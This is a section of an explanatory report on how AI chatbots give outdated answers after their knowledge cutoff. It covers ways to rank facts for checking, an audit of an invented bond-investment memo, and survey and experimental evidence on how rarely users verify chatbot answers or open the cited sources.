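| How the facts to check are chosen | Outdated facts found | Found out of 20 |
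|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 4 |
| Semantic entropy | 24% | 5 |
| Classifier trained to detect wrong answers | 29% | 6 |
| Entropy of the answer's first token | 45% | 9 |
| How often the fact changed in the past | 49% | 10 |
| Classifier trained to detect change | 63% | 13 |

First-token entropy did better here than its AUROC suggests. This can happen if many outdated answers are visibly uncertain but the rest are so confident that entropy ranks them near the bottom. A separate test on four models included only answers that named a real past or present holder. The change classifier found 66% of the outdated answers in that test, compared with 34% for the best existing method.

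The simulation assumed that every lookup returned the right answer, but real searches don't always do so. The six models were also small, and the questions asked for a single name rather than a growth rate or a page of advice. Most importantly, the classifier needs the model's internal vectors. A developer could use it to decide which questions to send to a web search, but users of commercial chatbots, such as a ministry or a pension fund with an ordinary subscription, cannot see those vectors.

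The rule based on past changes needs no such access, and it still found more than twice as many outdated facts as random checking. Users can apply a rough version from general knowledge, since most people know that interest rates change more often than constitutions.

### Checks a user can make

A user can find out where a model's knowledge of a field ends by switching off search and asking about dated events in that field. Asking the model for its cutoff is unreliable because models often misstate it. For American monetary policy, good questions concern the Federal Reserve's recent meetings. On 16 September 2026, its rate-setting committee voted 12–0 to raise its target range by 0.25 points to 3.75–4.00%, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Decision Nears as Markets Price a Hold and December Hike* (2026). Asking for the vote as well as the decision is useful because a rate can only rise, fall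 or stay the same, and a model that always guesses "no change" will score well in a year when rates rarely change. Someone working on European technology rules could ask about ChatGPT's legal status. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine in August 2026 (Shi, Gu and Zhu, *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, 2026).

Such a short test is weak mainly because a model's knowledge often declines gradually over several months, as the LLMLagBench results showed. A model that answers correctly about a famous event in June may not know about a minor tax change in the same month. Wrong answers or refusals on questions about several consecutive months are better evidence of outdated knowledge than any single reply.

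For each important figure, the user can ask which period it describes and when it was published. "Consumer prices rose by 2.4% in the year to February 2026" is easier to check than "Inflation is 2.4%", and anyone reading it in December can see that it is old. Asking also helps separate first releases from revised figures, which Claude Sonnet 3.5 blended when it recalled American growth rates. But a model can make up a date as easily as a number, and the sources that GPT-4 Turbo named for its inflation forecasts had no significant relationship to the forecasts. The reply is therefore useful only for finding the original table.

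Repeating a question in new conversations is better at detecting invented answers than outdated ones. Llama 3.1 gave four different sets of figures for British growth in 1973, which was a clear warning that they might be invented. An outdated answer usually comes back unchanged, so semantic entropy fails to flag it. If an invented figure has a 20% chance of recurring each time, three matching answers would occur only 4% of the time (0.2²), so a match makes invention unlikely. But a match does almost nothing to rule out an answer that was correct last year but is now outdated.

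Explicitly asking a model to search the web prevents it from choosing by default to answer from memory. The request works best when it names the institution that publishes the fact and the period wanted, for example the Federal Reserve's decision at its latest meeting. Even then, the model may not open the pages it finds, as happened when GPT-5.6 Luna named PayPal's former chief executive. The number of links in an answer does not show whether it is accurate either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* found that how often a model cited pages did not predict its accuracy. The share of answers with at least one citation ranged from 84.7% for Gemini 3 Pro to 98.3% for Gemini 3 Flash.

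Readers therefore need to open the cited page and check its date and whether its content still applies. Revell (2026), in *Federal Reserve makes interest rate decision ahead of midterms*, correctly reports that the Federal Reserve left rates unchanged on 28 October. An answer in December that cites this article to show that the Federal Reserve is holding rates would still mislead an investor, even though the source is recent, genuine and accurate. Models handle an old document much better when it carries an explicit end date, but news articles almost never have one. Readers can look for whatever would have replaced the page, such as the next meeting on the central bank's calendar or a newer edition of a report. The official record of the October meeting is the Federal Reserve's *FOMC Minutes, October 27-28, 2026* (2026).

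Finally, the user can put today's date and any known changes into the prompt, such as "Today is 8 December 2026. The Federal Reserve raised its rate in September." The date alone may make little difference, as the tests of superseded documents showed, and the user can list only the changes they already know about. A model may also accept a new fact without working out what follows from it, as Copilot did with the death of Pope Francis. Asking for the whole analysis again is therefore safer than correcting one number in the old one.

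### An audit of an investment memo

The memo in this example is invented, but the facts used to check it are real and were current on 8 December 2026. A British aid charity that spends in dollars holds $20 million in three-month US Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the American government. It asks a chatbot whether to move the money into ten-year government bonds. The chatbot's knowledge ends on 31 March 2026, and it answers from memory. It writes a memo recommending that the charity buy the bonds now, on the grounds that the Federal Reserve will soon cut interest rates and bond prices will rise.

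The expected profit comes from a standard approximation:

percentage change in price ≈ −D × change in yield

The yield is the annual return a buyer earns, and D, the bond's duration, measures how sensitive its price is to the yield. In the memo, the duration is 8 and the forecast is for yields to fall by half a percentage point. The price would then rise by about 4%, a gain of $800,000.

The memo rests on nine premises. To decide which to check first, the charity's treasurer can combine two judgements. The weight runs from 0, if a change would make no difference to the advice, to 3, if it could reverse it. The chance of change uses the same expression as the earlier calculation for premises, with L as the eight months since the cutoff and T as the average time between changes:

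priority = weight × (1 − exp(−L/T))

| Premise | Weight | Average time between changes | Chance of change | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation is 2.4%, close to the target | 2 | 1 month | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| The Federal Reserve's range is 3.50–3.75% | 2 | 6 months | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| Its next move will be a cut | 3 | 1 year | 0.49 | 1.5 |
| Jerome Powell is its chair | 1 | Term due to end in May 2026 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
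| The charity will not need the money for ten years | 3 | 3 years | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| The US economy grew by 2.8% in 2024 | 1 | 1 year (revisions) | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| The Federal Reserve aims for 2% inflation | 2 | 20 years | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Keir Starmer is the British prime minister | 0 | 3 years | 0.20 | 0 |
| A fall of half a point in yields raises the price by 4% | 3 | Never (arithmetic) | 0 | 0 |

The weights and times are rough guesses, and another treasurer might order the middle rows differently. The row for Powell departs from the formula because his fixed term gives a known date for a likely change. The inflation rate and the two premises about interest rates would probably rank near the top with any sensible guesses.

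Checking the first four premises takes a few minutes, and all four are out of date. The range has been 3.75–4.00% since September, so the second premise is wrong by a quarter of a point. The third is wrong about the direction. *The Fed is poised to raise rates again* (Revell, 2026) reports that markets expect an increase to 4.00–4.25% on Wednesday 9 December. ABC News' *Fed interest rate hike anticipated with inflation remaining stubbornly persistent* (2026) calls an increase this week "nearly certain" and says policymakers will probably signal at least one more for next year. The chair is now Kevin Warsh, and a photo caption in *December Fed Meeting* (Venema, Dittman and colleagues, 2026) confirms that he was already in the post at a press conference on 17 June.

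The latest inflation figure that Revell gives, 3.8%, comes from the price index for personal consumption, while the memo's 2.4% was the rise in the consumer price index in the year to February. The two indices cover different spending, so inflation has not necessarily risen by 1.4 points. The Federal Reserve's 2% target refers to the personal consumption index, so the memo compared the wrong measure with the target even when its figure was new. The conclusion is the same on either measure, since consumer price inflation had already reached 3.3% in March and ABC News describes inflation as worsening.

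These corrections remove the memo's main argument. Without rate cuts ahead, the treasurer has no good reason to expect an $800,000 gain from falling yields. If yields rose by half a point instead, the bonds would lose about the same amount. The bills have also become more attractive. If their yields follow the central bank's rate, September's increase and the one expected on Wednesday would together add half a point, or about $100,000 a year on $20 million. The revised advice would be to stay in bills for now and to consider ten-year bonds only if the charity wants a fixed income and can hold them until they mature.

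The audit shows that one reason for buying bonds has gone, but not that their prices are about to fall. Futures prices in October already implied a higher chance of a rate increase in December, according to EconoTimes, and bond prices usually reflect changes that investors expect. Long-term yields could even fall if higher rates convinced investors that inflation would come down.

The memo also omits the current yield on ten-year bonds, which matters more than several of the facts it includes. If they yield half a point more than bills, the charity would earn an extra $100,000 in the first year, but a rise in bond yields of only about 0.06 points (0.5 ÷ 8) would cancel that gain. Auditing the stated premises cannot reveal a missing one. The treasurer can ask the chatbot which facts, if different, would reverse its advice, although a model with outdated knowledge may omit the same facts again.

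Two of the remaining premises show why the ranking needs both judgements. The line about Starmer is also outdated, since Andy Burnham replaced him in July, but correcting it changes nothing. The charity's need for the money is very important, but the treasurer can't settle it by searching and has to ask colleagues whether a large project next year will require cash, because selling the bonds early could mean a loss.

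The corrected memo will itself need another check on 9 December, when the Federal Reserve announces its decision.

### How often users check

Most people who use chatbots say they sometimes check the answers, but few say they always do. In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 39 said never and 14 said always. The most common methods included looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources.

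People rarely open the sources cited in AI summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults through March 2025. When a page of Google results included an AI summary, people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits and on an ordinary result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. The 1% figure may be slightly low because the study counted only the first three sources in each summary.

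Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern for ChatGPT in records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. Users visited an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google searches. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it. Many of the sessions involved no web search, and some were for tasks such as drafting a letter, so the 5.4% figure understates how often people open a source when they have one and need it.

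These results do not contradict the survey, because somebody who checks one answer in fifty belongs to the 94.7% but would rarely click. Even people whose task is to judge accuracy may not click much. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine chatbots. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references but clicked on only about 12% of them. They were still highly satisfied with the answers.

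Checking also helps less than expected. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants could search the web freely, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Of the participants, 82 consulted non-AI pages for all six questions and 63 for none. The chatbot's links made up only about 1% of the non-AI pages visited. People who opened more non-AI pages were no more accurate. The researchers suggest that participants often stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot.

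One of the six questions also went out of date. It asked which country had the most forest per person, and the correct answer was Suriname. Soon after the experiment, the underlying sources changed and the answer became Guyana.

The evidence on checking an answer with a second chatbot is mixed. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who tended to consult other AI tools gave more correct answers. But individuals did no better on the questions where they consulted more tools, so the difference may be due to the people rather than the extra checks. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared several aids for judging AI answers and found that people missed more errors when the aid was a language model's verdict. Also, if both models answer from memory and their training data ended before a fact changed, they will probably give the same outdated answer.

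People may feel no less confident when they accept a false answer. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), up to 51.3% of participants accepted plausible but false answers about a video without checking the video. Their average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 whether or not the AI was right. Outdated answers could be even harder to notice, since they may match what the reader remembers from last year.

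Labels that show a model's confidence are unlikely to solve this. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked its answer. In their experiment with 5,151 people, labels and source icons had only a small effect on how accurate people thought an answer was. General warnings also have a weak record. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a trial in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnoses.

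Specific warnings look more promising. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. An office could apply this by telling staff when a model's knowledge ends and which facts in their field have changed since, such as the policy rate or the name of a minister. None of the 18 studies in the review's summary table tested this kind of warning.
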